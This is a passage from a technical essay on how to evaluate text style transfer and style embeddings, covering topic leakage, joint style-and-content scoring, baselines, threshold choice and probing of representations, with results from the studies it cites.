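where C is the passage and S is the style label. H(S) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and I(C; S) is the part of it that disappears once the passage is known. If every translation has its own passages, α is 0. If all of them have the same passages, α is 1. The formula also works for Anna and Ben, with subject in place of passage. Their label carries 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.72 remains once the subject is known, so α is 0.72. That sounds like a lot of overlap, yet the subject alone still gives 80% accuracy.

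A classifier trained on two translations with no shared passages scored 94.9% on test texts arranged the same way, but 55.3% on test texts with fully shared passages, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on shared passages scored 86.7% on the test with shared passages and 87.4% on the test without them. These scores are lower than 94.9%, but they are much better evidence that the classifier learned style. The experiment covers one kind of classifier and one book, and α counts only identical passages, so two different psalms of praise count as having nothing in common.

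An older approach counts grammatical constructions and function words such as "the", "of" and "but". Gero and colleagues trace its reputation to the *Federalist Papers*, where such counts helped settle who wrote the disputed essays. They suggest that writers don't deliberately express style through function words, and that the counts are a by-product of larger choices. Topic can still affect the counts, since a report on a women's match is full of "she" and a guide to tax returns is full of "you" and "if".

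Masking is a related method. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) uses POSNoise, a program that replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their part of speech and leaves function words and punctuation unchanged. "The striker scored twice" would become something like "The NOUN VERB ADVERB". The program removes the noun "striker" but would leave a pronoun such as "she".

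A style embedding is a vector computed from a text and meant to place texts of similar style close together. Most style embedding models are trained on authorship. LUAR, trained on Reddit posts, and STAR, trained on several social media sources, both learn to pull texts by one author together and push texts by different authors apart. To score an imitation, the tester takes the cosine between its vector and that of a real sample. This works without listing the style's features in advance, but training on authorship also rewards a model for encoding authors' favourite subjects. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared literary authors with a reference corpus and related changes in the spread of their embeddings to changes in several families of features. For Proust and Yourcenar, the strongest correlation, about 0.2, was with named entities such as the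 names of people and places, which are mostly content.

Authorship verification asks whether the same person wrote two texts. Used as a style test, it compares the generator's output with texts that the target author really wrote. Forensic linguists like to express the result as a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log [ p(score | same author) / p(score | different authors) ]

A positive value supports the claim that one person wrote both texts, while a value near zero is inconclusive. Verification can respond to combinations of habits that no single label covers, but it needs enough text. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) argues that an author's style shows only over enough writing, since one sentence is unlikely to reveal, for example, whether someone habitually replaces letters with numbers. Developers try to control for subject by testing on "cross-topic"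 pairs. According to *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024), some of the supposedly new topics resemble those in the training data, so a system can pass without being robust to a change of topic.

Finally, a tester can ask a language model to describe a style or to say which of two texts is closer to a sample. This needs no training data, but a description such as "enthusiastic sports commentary" mixes a tone with a subject. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, warn that such descriptions also miss nuances and reflect the biases and hallucinations of the model that writes them. They instead had three language models answer 300,000 questions under random combinations of 1,010 written style instructions, then trained a decoder to recover the instructions from the answers' style embeddings.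 Choosing the instructions at random stops the question's topic from predicting the style. What counts as style is still debatable, because an instruction such as "Show overwhelming joy", which is in their set, would also change the content of some texts, including most letters of condolence.

### Training on pairs that share a topic

Wegmann and colleagues changed the training data for style embeddings. Each training item has three Reddit posts: an anchor, another post by the same author, and a post by somebody else. The model has to place the anchor closer to its author's other post than to the third post. In the version without content control, the third post is chosen at random, so the model can often identify the author's post by its subject. In another version, the third post comes from the same subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject) as the anchor. In the strictest version, it comes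 from the same conversation, so it is usually about the same thing as the anchor, while the author's other post often isn't.

The table shows how the three versions did on new authors. AUC is the chance that a same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a different-author pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows results on the STEL-or-Content test.

| Source of the stranger's post in training | AUC, random strangers | AUC, strangers from the same conversation | STEL-or-Content accuracy |
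|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Same subreddit | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The model without content control scores best when the strangers are random, but it loses most of its advantage over guessing when they come from the same conversation. The model with the strictest control hardly changes, so someone who saw only the first column would choose the wrong model.

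This approach is weakened by the fact that posts in one conversation can differ in content. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors, whatever their style. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a training item in which the anchor and another post by the same author both praise a Spider-Man game, while a different author's post complains that there is no Android version. Training on that item teaches the model to match posts by topic.

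Patel and colleagues therefore made the pairs artificially. They chose 40 features, such as active voice, contractions and emojis, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each, one sentence with the feature and one without it or with less of it. One anchor is an active sentence about a Dolce & Gabbana leather item. Its positive example p is an active sentence about tropical diseases, and its negative example n is the anchor's own statement in the passive. Training reduces

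L = Σ max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

where f gives the embedding, a is the anchor and m is a margin of 0.1. The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to p than to n by at least the margin. An embedding of topic would do badly here, because the sentence with the same content is the one to push away. In half of the items n has different content from the anchor, so the model can't succeed just by avoiding similar content.

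Annotators judged the feature to be correctly present or absent 92% of the time. But the list of features is open to the same objection as Kim and Jurgens's. It includes positive sentiment and sarcasm, so an embedding trained on it may count a reversed opinion as a change of style.

Another remedy is to change the model's architecture. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses separate encoders for style and content, and a discriminator trained to keep the two independent.

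### Tests in which style and topic disagree

Even with better training data, showing that an embedding measures style requires test items that separate style from topic. STEL, an earlier test that Wegmann and colleagues built on, gives the model two anchor sentences with the same content but different styles, for example one informal and one formal, and two more sentences that also share their content with each other. The model has to match the sentences by style. Since the two pairs are about different subjects, topic neither helps nor harms the model's performance.

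STEL-or-Content makes topic harmful. Here is an invented item:

- Anchor: "hey can u send me that report"
- Same style, different content: "gonna be late, traffic is awful lol"
- Same content, different style: "Could you please send me the report?"

The model passes if its vector for the anchor is closer to the sentence about traffic. Random guessing would pass half the time. The untrained RoBERTa model that Wegmann and colleagues started from passed 5% of the time, although it scored 80% on ordinary STEL. Its vectors therefore captured the differences in style, but shared content affected them far more. Even the best version in the table passed only 42% of the time, so it usually placed the anchor closer to the sentence with the same content.

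That 0.42 also averages very unequal scores. The model scored 0.69 on formality, 0.24 on complexity, 0.04 on contractions and 0.03 on replacing letters with numbers, and formality made up nearly half of the items. When Patel and colleagues weighted these four features and emojis equally, Wegmann and colleagues' embedding scored 0.22, StyleDistance 0.29 and LUAR 0.03. In a test they label out-of-domain, they trained the purely synthetic version of StyleDistance on only 34 of the 40 features. Its average fell from 0.31 to 0.22, and its score on contractions fell from 0.22 to zero. An embedding should therefore be tested on the particular style the generator has to produce.

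As Wegmann and colleagues note, a model could get a perfect score without representing style at all, by avoiding similar content. The test should therefore be used alongside ordinary STEL or a verification test. Some items may also be faulty, because STEL only guarantees that one sentence of a pair is more formal than the other. If the "informal" sentence about traffic were rather stiff, the polite request might be closer to the anchor in style.

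The broadest comparison is *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of 40 models on 96 datasets. On its tests of content independence, which extend STEL-or-Content, the synthetic version of StyleDistance scored 46.1%, StyleDistance 44.2% and Wegmann and colleagues' embedding 32.3%. STAR scored 14.1% and the two versions of LUAR about 11%. Patel and colleagues had trained StyleDistance on two of the eleven datasets in these tests. Without those two, its lead over the Wegmann embedding shrinks to about 2 points.

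The ranking changes when topic can help identify the author. When topic could be used to verify authorship, STAR had an AUC of 88.4 out of 100, compared with 79.4 for the Wegmann embedding. When topic gave no clue, STAR fell to 58.3 and the Wegmann embedding to 65.6. LUAR was far ahead at finding other texts by the same author, but an author's texts may share a topic. In a small retrieval test, LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, but this is weak evidence that it judges style better, for the same reason. Simple counts of 390 function words and 69 phrases scored 36.5 overall, compared with about 51 for the best embeddings. These counts are a poor measure on their own but a useful check, because anyone can see which words caused a difference.

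### When both candidates answer the same request

A company that wants a model to write emails in a customer's own voice faces a harder version of the problem, because the outputs are long and the style belongs to one person. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested the usual metrics on 636 items from eight kinds of writing, including news, song lyrics, emails and short stories. Each item has a reference text and two candidates, and the metric has to pick the one closer in style to the reference. They ran it in three settings:

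1. One candidate is by the author of the reference. The other is by someone else and is a different kind of text, such as a news report instead of a song.
2. Both candidates are the same kind of text, by different authors.
3. A language model wrote both candidates in answer to the same query, but saw a sample of the author's writing for only one of them. The metric should pick that one.

| Metric | Different kind of text (%) | Different author (%) | Same query (%) |
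|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |
| o4-mini as judge | 91.7 | 75.0 | 59.7 |
| StyleDistance | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| Wegmann embedding | 91.0 | 67.0 | 55.8 |
| BLEU | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |

Average accuracy fell between the easiest setting and the same-query setting, in relative terms by 38.3% for style embeddings, 26.7% for word-overlap measures and 11.3% for language-model judges. The embeddings' accuracy dropped from about 92% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

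The judges' small average fall is misleading. The average covers seven models, and the weakest did worse than chance in the easy setting, so their scores had little room to fall. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.7% to 41.8%. The prompt allowed answers such as "both" and "none", and Llama averaged 51% in a separate trial that forced a choice between the two candidates. GPT-4.1 fell by 29% and o4-mini by 35%, so the strong judges were about as sensitive to the change as the other metrics.

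The drop shows that success at telling news from lyrics is little evidence that a metric can detect one person's style in an answer to a fixed request. Topic may not account for the whole drop, because news and lyrics also differ in style, so some of the accuracy in the easy setting was legitimate. The right answer is also less certain in the same-query setting, because the generator may have made little use of the sample and both candidates share the generator's habits, so even a perfect measure of style might score lower there. But the embeddings lost 25 of their 35 points between the first two settings, where people wrote all the texts, so the generator can't have caused that part of the drop.

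BLEU's respectable result on same-query items should also be treated with some caution. Jangra and colleagues point out that the generator may have reproduced memorised phrases, since the source texts are older than its training data. GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU on these items could also have been due to chance. A majority vote of BLEU, two versions of ROUGE and the two style embeddings reached 68.2%, about level with GPT-4.1. However, Jangra and colleagues picked that combination because it did best on the same data, so it would probably do slightly worse on new data.

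### Author imitation as a measure of style strength

Zeng and Nini's study of imitation controls content by using the same source text for every target author in a collection. From each collection of emails, text messages or tweets, they picked one text by an author who was not a target. They then had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of each target, with samples of that target's writing in the prompt. Six verification methods compared each rewrite with the target's real texts. Because the source was the same, differences between the targets' scores can't come from differences in what the source says.

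Most of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, so the results generally indicated that the target had not written the text. They differed little across four ways of prompting, which ranged from a single sentence to a plan with several drafts. Scores from one neural method, AdHominem, were near zero and so mostly inconclusive. Rejections were clearest for tweets and least clear for emails.

Fixing the source doesn't remove every influence of topic. The rewrite keeps the source's topic, which may be far from the target author's usual subjects, and a neural method could reject it for that reason alone. Zeng and Nini masked the content words for the three methods that don't use neural networks. Those methods also rejected most of the imitations, so topic is unlikely to be the main explanation for the rejections.

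GPT-4o's rewrites had a higher type–token ratio than the writing of the people it was imitating, meaning they used more distinct words for the same length. They also had higher entropy and compressed less well, which both indicate less repetition. People reuse their favourite phrases, and the imitations didn't reuse them enough. This fits the results for n-gram tracing, a method that looks for shared sequences of characters.

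Some methods rejected the imitations more often than they rejected real texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails by other authors (1 / 1.69) and wrongly accepted the rest. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and STAR were partly detecting machine-written text. If so, a rejection may depend more on the text being machine-written than on its being unlike the target's, and the score understates how much of the target's style the generator picked up. A tester can check whether the writing samples had an effect by also scoring a plain rewrite that the same model made without them. If the imitation is much closer to the target than the plain rewrite is, the samples had an effect, even if both texts fail verification.

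Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six models available in January 2026 could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model received three reviews by one reviewer and wrote a new one about a product category that the three didn't cover. Using two sets of reviews and two prompts for each reviewer gave 400 reviews per model. The study measured style by the cosine distance between LUAR embeddings. Real reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, reviews by different people were 0.371 apart, and a threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the reviewer's own reviews was below 0.265.

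| Writer | Successful imitations (%) | Sentences identical to one in the sample (simple prompt, detailed prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5 | 743, 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 | 11, 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5 | 38, 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 2, 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 | 13, 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 34, 47 |
| The human authors | – | 58 |

Gemini copied whole sentences from the samples, although the detailed prompt told it not to. The last column reflects this copying, which makes Gemini's large apparent lead over the other models misleading. The human figure, from comparing three of an author's reviews with the other three, shows that people repeat themselves too, but far less often. Gupta and Ishihara also measured shared three-word sequences with a Jaccard score, the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Each author's highest score averaged above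 0.9 for Gemini and 0.33 for the human authors.

Copying a sentence lowers the distance because it reproduces the author's style perfectly, but it also reproduces the author's content. In one case, Gemini copied a remark about a Proctor-Silex appliance and changed only the brand. The other models' low scores are easier to interpret. Claude's average distance was 0.377, about the same as between the writing of two strangers.

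Gupta and Ishihara's choice of authors probably made imitation easier. They took the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, and every pair of real reviews by the same author in this group passes the threshold. Within this group, the more consistent authors were easier to imitate for five of the six models. Ordinary writers would probably be harder to imitate, though current models may also be better at it than those from January.

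The study relies on LUAR for its style score, and STEB ranks LUAR near the bottom for content independence. Adding a second embedding with better content control would make the result more reliable, but copied sentences would still match the original on any measure. Wang and colleagues used BLEU to look for reused phrases in the output of EDITORS. A tester can also delete the copied sentences and score what remains. Until someone does that for Gemini's reviews, the 32.5% is an upper limit on how often Gemini imitated an author's style without copying.

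## Scoring content and style together

Each output in a test has a content result and a style result. Many studies report the average of each over the whole test set. These two averages don't show how often a single output has both the right content and the right style, which is what a user most wants to know.

Suppose two systems each rewrite 100 emails to make them polite. System A gets both style and content right in 70 emails and both wrong in the other 30. System B gets both right in 40, only the style right in 30, and only the content right in the other 30. Each system passes the style check on 70% of emails and the content check on 70%, so any score computed from those two averages alone is the same for both.

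If a fraction a of the outputs pass on style and a fraction b pass on content, the fraction that pass on both can be anything from max(0, a + b − 1) to the smaller of a and b. The study that introduced EDITORS reports separate scores of 55.1% for style and 68.2 out of 100 for content. If the content score is treated as a pass rate, between 23% and 55% of the passages pass on both.

In the extreme case, a program copies the source half the time and otherwise prints an unrelated polite sentence. It scores 50% on content and 50% on style, but none of its outputs passes both checks.

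### Scoring each item before averaging

Krishna and colleagues built almost exactly this program to show what was wrong with the field's scoring. They also surveyed 23 papers on style transfer and found that only five combined their measures into one score. Three of the five averaged each measure and then combined the averages. Three, including one that did both, combined the scores for each sentence before averaging, using a method designed for human ratings.

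Their own formula works with automatic scores:

J = (1/|X|) Σₓ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

X is the set of test sentences. ACC(x) is 1 if a classifier labels the output as having the requested style and 0 otherwise. FL(x) is 1 if a second classifier labels the output as grammatical and 0 otherwise. SIM(x) is a graded score for content similarity. An output with the wrong style therefore scores zero, however much content it keeps.

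The table shows their results for formality. The old score is the geometric mean of the three averages. The mixed program copied the source with probability 0.4 and otherwise printed a random sentence in the target style.

| System | Style | Content | Fluency | Old score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the source | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
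| Subramanian and colleagues' model | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Deep latent sequence model | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

Under the old score, a program that never attempts the task scores about the same as two leading systems of the time, ahead by a fraction of a point. On a second task, imitating Shakespeare, it beats one of them and loses to the other. Under J, it falls far behind both.

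For the real systems, J is close to the product of the three averages, which is 20.2 for Subramanian and colleagues' model, 20.0 for the deep latent sequence model and 44.4 for STRAP. Only the mixed program has a J far below its product, at 7.3 compared with 20.4. Scoring each item first therefore barely changed the comparison between real systems here. It is still useful because it avoids overrating systems that do well on different checks with different outputs, and the tester already has the scores it needs.

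Even output unrelated to the input gets a J above zero, because unrelated sentences get some credit for similarity. The figures in the table imply that the random formal sentences scored about 11 out of 100 for content, so a program that printed only such sentences would have a J of roughly 10. That is a better baseline than zero for judging the 20.0.

Krishna and colleagues also had people judge content and fluency as pass or fail. With these judgments included, STRAP succeeded on 41.3% of the formality items, compared with 10.0% and 7.3% for the two older systems.

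### Baselines that every test should include

A joint score is only as reliable as the checks it combines. The easiest way to find a weak check is to see whether programs that can't do the task pass it.

| Baseline | What a good score would expose |
|---|---|
| Copy the source | The content measure rewards doing nothing, or many sources already have the target style |
| Rewrite the source plainly, ignoring the style request | The style measure gives credit for any rewording, or for the model's usual manner |
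| Print a random text in the target style | The content check passes unrelated texts |
| Add a few style words to the source | The style classifier only looks for keywords |

In *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019), unchanged copies of the source text had a higher BLEU score than the best system. The test used 1,000 restaurant reviews that people had rewritten with the opposite sentiment. Against those rewrites, the copies scored 31.4 and the best system scored 22.5, but only 2.4% of the copies had the requested sentiment. The second baseline matters because a model's output can keep the facts and seem to have a style that was not requested, as happened with the restaurant generator without style input.

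The fourth baseline, a made-up one, is the hardest for joint scoring to detect. Asked to make "Send the report by Friday" informal, it outputs "Send the report by Friday lol u know". This keeps every fact, and a classifier that looks for "lol" will label it informal. Because the same output passes both checks, scoring each item first does not catch the problem. A fluency check might, though perhaps not when the requested style is informal. The real remedy is a better style classifier or a human reader. In the restaurant corpus this trick would be partly legitimate, since PERSONAGE itself creates styles by inserting phrases such as "you know".

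Training can push real systems towards the same trick. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) notes that a model can easily get a perfect style score by producing only words typical of the target style. *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) found that a generator trained only to satisfy a classifier sometimes turned neutral words into sentiment words. A system in *Style Transfer for Texts* (Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues, 2019) turned the complaint "no call, no nothing" into "deliciously call, deliciously community".

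Tikhonov and colleagues also describe a way to cheat after the system has generated its outputs. A program replaces every output that has the wrong style with a copy of another output from the same batch, choosing the one that has the right style and shares the most words with the source. Style accuracy rises to 100%, and the change in BLEU stays within the system's normal variation. J would probably rise too, because each replaced output's score goes from zero to the substitute's similarity score. A pass-or-fail content check would stop most of this, since a substitute with different content would fail it.

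*SimpleStyle* (2022) argues for a more demanding baseline, a simple system built on the same underlying model as the new method and optimised directly on the evaluation metrics. Its own baseline of this kind reached the best published results. If a new method can't beat this baseline, its score may come from the base model and from optimising the metrics.

### One model, many balances

A single model can often produce quite different scores depending on its settings. STRAP, for example, has a setting p that can be changed without retraining. The model picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, and p controls how many candidates are eligible. On the formality task, raising p from 0 to 0.9 increased style accuracy from 67.7% to 76.8% but lowered content similarity from 72.5 to 62.9.

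The point at which training stops also matters. Pang and Gimpel (2018) followed one model as it learned to make negative reviews positive in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*. The test sentence was "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word".

| Passes through the training data | Style accuracy | Similarity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
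| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | Praise for the food that breaks off in mid-sentence |
| 3.3 | 0.72 | 0.75 | An owner, no longer a host, goes "to to the table" and smiles |
| 7.5 | 0.58 | 0.81 | The host still walks to the table, but the ending becomes "are quite perfect" |

Other models set the balance through the training loss. *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida, 2021) uses a loss that includes λ times an estimate of how much the encoder's output reveals about the style label. A larger λ generally made the sentiment easier to change but lost more of the content. How finely λ could adjust this balance depended on the estimate. One earlier estimate allowed only light or strong removal of style, and even strong removal changed the sentiment only about 40% of the time, compared with 80% for other models. When a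 discriminator replaced the estimate, the output began to stutter once λ reached 5.

Comparing two systems at one setting each may therefore show only that their designers preferred different balances. Mir and colleagues trained or ran three systems at several settings and plotted style change against content preservation. The curves showed that two of the systems were about equally good, though one badly chosen point for each would have made them look very different. The third lost more naturalness as the style changed. The curves are rough, with only three to five settings per system, but they are much more informative than single points.

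Settings in the middle of a curve can offer a much better trade-off than those at the ends. With Subramanian and colleagues' model, a setting between the two extremes described earlier had 85% style accuracy and a BLEU of 24.2. Its BLEU was almost ten points higher than at the more accurate extreme, while its accuracy was two points lower.

Someone choosing a system can use the curves to compare style at the content standard the job requires, such as 98% of emails with every fact intact. If one system's curve is higher everywhere, that system is the better choice at any standard. If the curves cross, the better system depends on the standard.

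### Repeated runs and error bars

Training starts from random numbers, so the same code can produce a better or worse model each time it runs. Tikhonov and colleagues trained each of several systems five times from scratch. Between runs of the same system, style accuracy varied by up to 5 points and BLEU by up to 8. The ranges for different systems overlapped considerably, so some published improvements may be due to chance.

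This variation matters to anyone comparing methods. A company deciding whether to use one finished model can ignore it, since the company will never retrain the model. It does have to allow for the limited number of test items. If a share q of n items succeed, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n)

STRAP's 41.3% came from 150 items, so its margin of error is about 8 points. That is small compared with its lead of more than 30 points, but it would be larger than a lead of 3 points. If the model chooses words at random, the tester should also generate several outputs for each source, because a second attempt may succeed where the first failed.

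### What multiplying by fluency loses

J gives an output no credit if the fluency classifier rejects it. This is sensible for garbled text, but some styles deliberately break standard grammar. Krishna and colleagues ran their classifier on genuine texts in 11 styles. It accepted only 48.2% of sentences by James Joyce and 40.2% of lines from Romantic poetry. It accepted 56.4% of tweets in African American English, against 79.9% of English tweets in general, so the check also penalises a dialect.

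Including fluency in the score can reverse a ranking. When STRAP rewrote texts as Romantic poetry, the score for style and content alone rose from 33.5 at p = 0 to 35.6 at 0.6 and 36.8 at 0.9. With fluency included, the score fell from 17.2 to 16.2 and 13.0. Low fluency put p = 0.9 last, even though the classifier accepted 40.3% of the outputs at that setting, almost exactly its rate for real poetry.

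If the style, content and fluency scores are multiplied together, a low result also doesn't show which check failed. Fluency isn't really part of the claim being tested. Pauli and colleagues point out that it is not specific to style transfer, and they see no need to judge it against the source. It seems better to report a joint score for style and content, and to report fluency separately, alongside the fluency of genuine target texts for comparison.

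### Choosing the pass mark

Turning graded scores into passes requires a threshold, and which system ranks higher can depend on where it is set. Suppose every output of system A scores 0.75 for content, while half of system B's outputs score 0.95 and half score 0.50. Half of B's outputs pass at a threshold of either 0.7 or 0.8, but all of A's pass at 0.7 and none at 0.8.

Scores that combine averages have the same difficulty. Pang objects that a plain geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equally important, though accuracy might range from 0.4 to 0.6 on one dataset and from 0.8 to 0.9 on another. Pang and Gimpel therefore subtract a minimum from each measure before multiplying, and count anything below the minimum as zero. They fitted the minimums to human preferences within 300 pairs of outputs, which resulted in minimums of 63 for style accuracy and 71 for similarity, both out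 of 100. Their full formula also includes a term for fluency.

With the fluency term left out, these minimums change which of the three training stages in the table above scores highest. The plain product of accuracy and similarity is highest for the first stage, whose output is nonsense about food (0.57, against 0.54 for the middle stage and 0.47 for the last). With the fitted minimums, the first stage scores zero because its similarity is too low, and the last scores zero because its accuracy is too low, so the middle stage scores highest. If both minimums were 50, the first stage would again score highest, with 37 × 15 = 555 against the middle stage's 22 × 25 = 550.

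The pass mark therefore belongs in the note the tester writes beforehand about what must not change. If no mark is obviously right, reporting the joint pass rate at several marks lets readers see whether the ranking depends on the choice.

### A joint score from 2026

Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, combine small adapters trained on well-documented authors to imitate a new author from 16 texts. Their joint score is

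Joint = √(Toward × MIS)

Toward measures how far a rewrite moves towards the target author in a style embedding, and MIS measures whether the source and the rewrite imply each other. The joint score combines the two for each of 100 pairs of source and target authors, and the final score is the average over all pairs. This is better than combining two overall averages, but each pair has 16 test sentences, so a program could still score well by copying some of them and replacing the others with quotations from the target author.

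AuthorMix was rewarded during training for raising this score, so Thillainathan and colleagues retrained a rival system, ASTRAPOP, with the same reward. Its best score was 0.30, compared with 0.34 for AuthorMix. They also rescored every system with a style embedding and a content measure that were not used to train AuthorMix.

| System | Joint score, original measures | Joint score, new measures |
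|---|---|---|
| AuthorMix | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| TinyStyler | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| ASTRAPOP, original training | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 with 16 examples | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| STYLL | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Neutral rewrite, no target style | 0.05 | 0.39 |

AuthorMix stays first, which is good evidence that it did more than exploit its own reward. The order below it changes a lot, and STYLL rises from near the bottom to joint second. The neutral rewrite, which ignores the target author, ties with GPT-5.1 under the new measures. Thillainathan and colleagues cite the neutral rewrite's very low style score under the original embedding as a sign that their metric tracks style. The new embedding does badly on the same test, since it gives the neutral rewrite 0.21 for style and GPT-5.1 only 0.23.

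## Testing whether a model's internal representations are separated

Tests on a generator's outputs can't show whether it represents style and content separately, because the decoder can produce a new style even when the content code still contains the original one. This matters when the code itself will be used, for example to share the content of patients' complaints while hiding who wrote them.

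### Probing a code

A probe tests whether someone could read the style from a code that should hold only content.

1. Freeze the encoder so that its weights stop changing.
2. Run texts with known styles through it and save the content code of each.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the style from these codes alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on texts that played no part in training the encoder or the probe.
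5. Compare the result with chance and with the accuracy of a classifier that reads the original texts.

Chance means the score from always guessing the most common style. If 60% of the texts are formal, a probe that scores 62% has detected almost no style information. The classifier's score on the original texts shows how much style information there was to remove. If the classifier scores only 65%, a low probe score is weak evidence that the model separated style from content.

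The same steps can test whether the style code contains information about content. Content has no single label, so the tester has to choose questions, such as whether a review is about food or drink, and a pass applies only to those questions.

A successful probe proves that the label is readable from the code. A failed probe doesn't prove that it isn't, because, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, the classifier may have been too weak or badly trained. For example, a code might consist of two numbers that have the same sign for every formal text and opposite signs for every informal one. A simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers will typically score about 50%, although multiplying them would reveal the style of every text. Trying several kinds of probe therefore helps, as does running each one on an encoder that wasn't trained to hide the style, because a probe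 that fails there too is itself at fault.

As with Anna and Ben, the probe may also be predicting the style label only from the topic, so the texts for the probe should cover the same content in every style.

Probes can detect content in a style embedding that distance-based tests miss. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, probed two style embeddings with sentences such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious." Each sentence was about a food or a drink and was positive or negative, with all four combinations equally common. A classifier could tell food from drink with 97% accuracy using the StyleDistance embedding and 96% using Wegmann and colleagues' embedding. Yet both embeddings had done comparatively well on content independence in the STEB benchmark. Both results can hold because STEB's tests measure whether content outweighs style in the distance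 between two vectors, while a probe can use even a small amount of content information and ignore the rest of the vector.

Wibisono and Wang then trained their own encoder to produce separate content and style codes, counting adjectives as style. From the content code, probes predicted whether a sentence was about food or drink with 100% accuracy and its sentiment with 53%. From the style code, they predicted sentiment with 100% accuracy and food or drink with 52%. These results are nearly perfect, but the probes missed errors that appear when the codes are decoded into text. A sentence calling broccoli "magnificent and flavorful" came back as "delicious and delicious". The style probe tested only whether the adjectives were positive, so it couldn't detect that the model had lost the adjectives themselves.

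### A discriminator at chance and a probe at 85%

In adversarial training, a discriminator learns to predict the style from the code while the encoder learns to prevent this. The discriminator's final score can be a badly misleading test of whether the encoder has succeeded. Subramanian and colleagues showed this in 2018 by training a model to hide the sentiment of reviews, with increasing weight λ on the adversarial term, and then training a fresh classifier on the finished codes.

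| Adversarial weight λ | Discriminator during training (%) | Fresh classifier afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 93.8 |
| 0.01 | 75.5 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 86.1 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 85.2 |

At the highest weight, the discriminator was close to guessing, while the fresh classifier was right 85% of the time. A classifier on the original reviews scored 97.7%, so the training had removed only a little of the information a classifier could use. The fresh classifier had the same design as the discriminator, so a more powerful design can't explain its higher accuracy. It was also at a disadvantage, because it was scored on test reviews, while the discriminator's scores come from training.

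Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that adversarial training removed only some of the demographic information from encoded tweets. Their encoders learned to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the encoding. The race label was based on the author's location and choice of words, so in practice it was close to a label for dialect. When the encoder predicted sentiment and the adversary predicted race, the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, but a new attacker with the same design and data reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, the figure was 59.7%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, new attackers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% without adversarial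 training.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, weighting it more heavily and using several at once. This helped, but no setting worked best everywhere or stopped the leak completely. Five adversaries lowered the figure from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

The discriminator's score is misleading because the encoder keeps changing and the discriminator lags behind. Suppose the code is a single number, +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. Once the discriminator has learned this rule, the encoder can make its predictions wrong by swapping the signs. The discriminator then learns the new rule, and the encoder swaps the signs back. Over all of training, the discriminator may be right only half the time, even though the sign always indicates the sentiment. When training stops, the signs stay fixed, and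 a fresh classifier learns the rule easily.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Mutual information measures how much a code Z reveals about a label Y:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the code. The result is zero only if the label and the code are independent, which is what separation requires.

A probe gives a lower bound. With two equally common labels, a probe with accuracy a shows that the code holds at least

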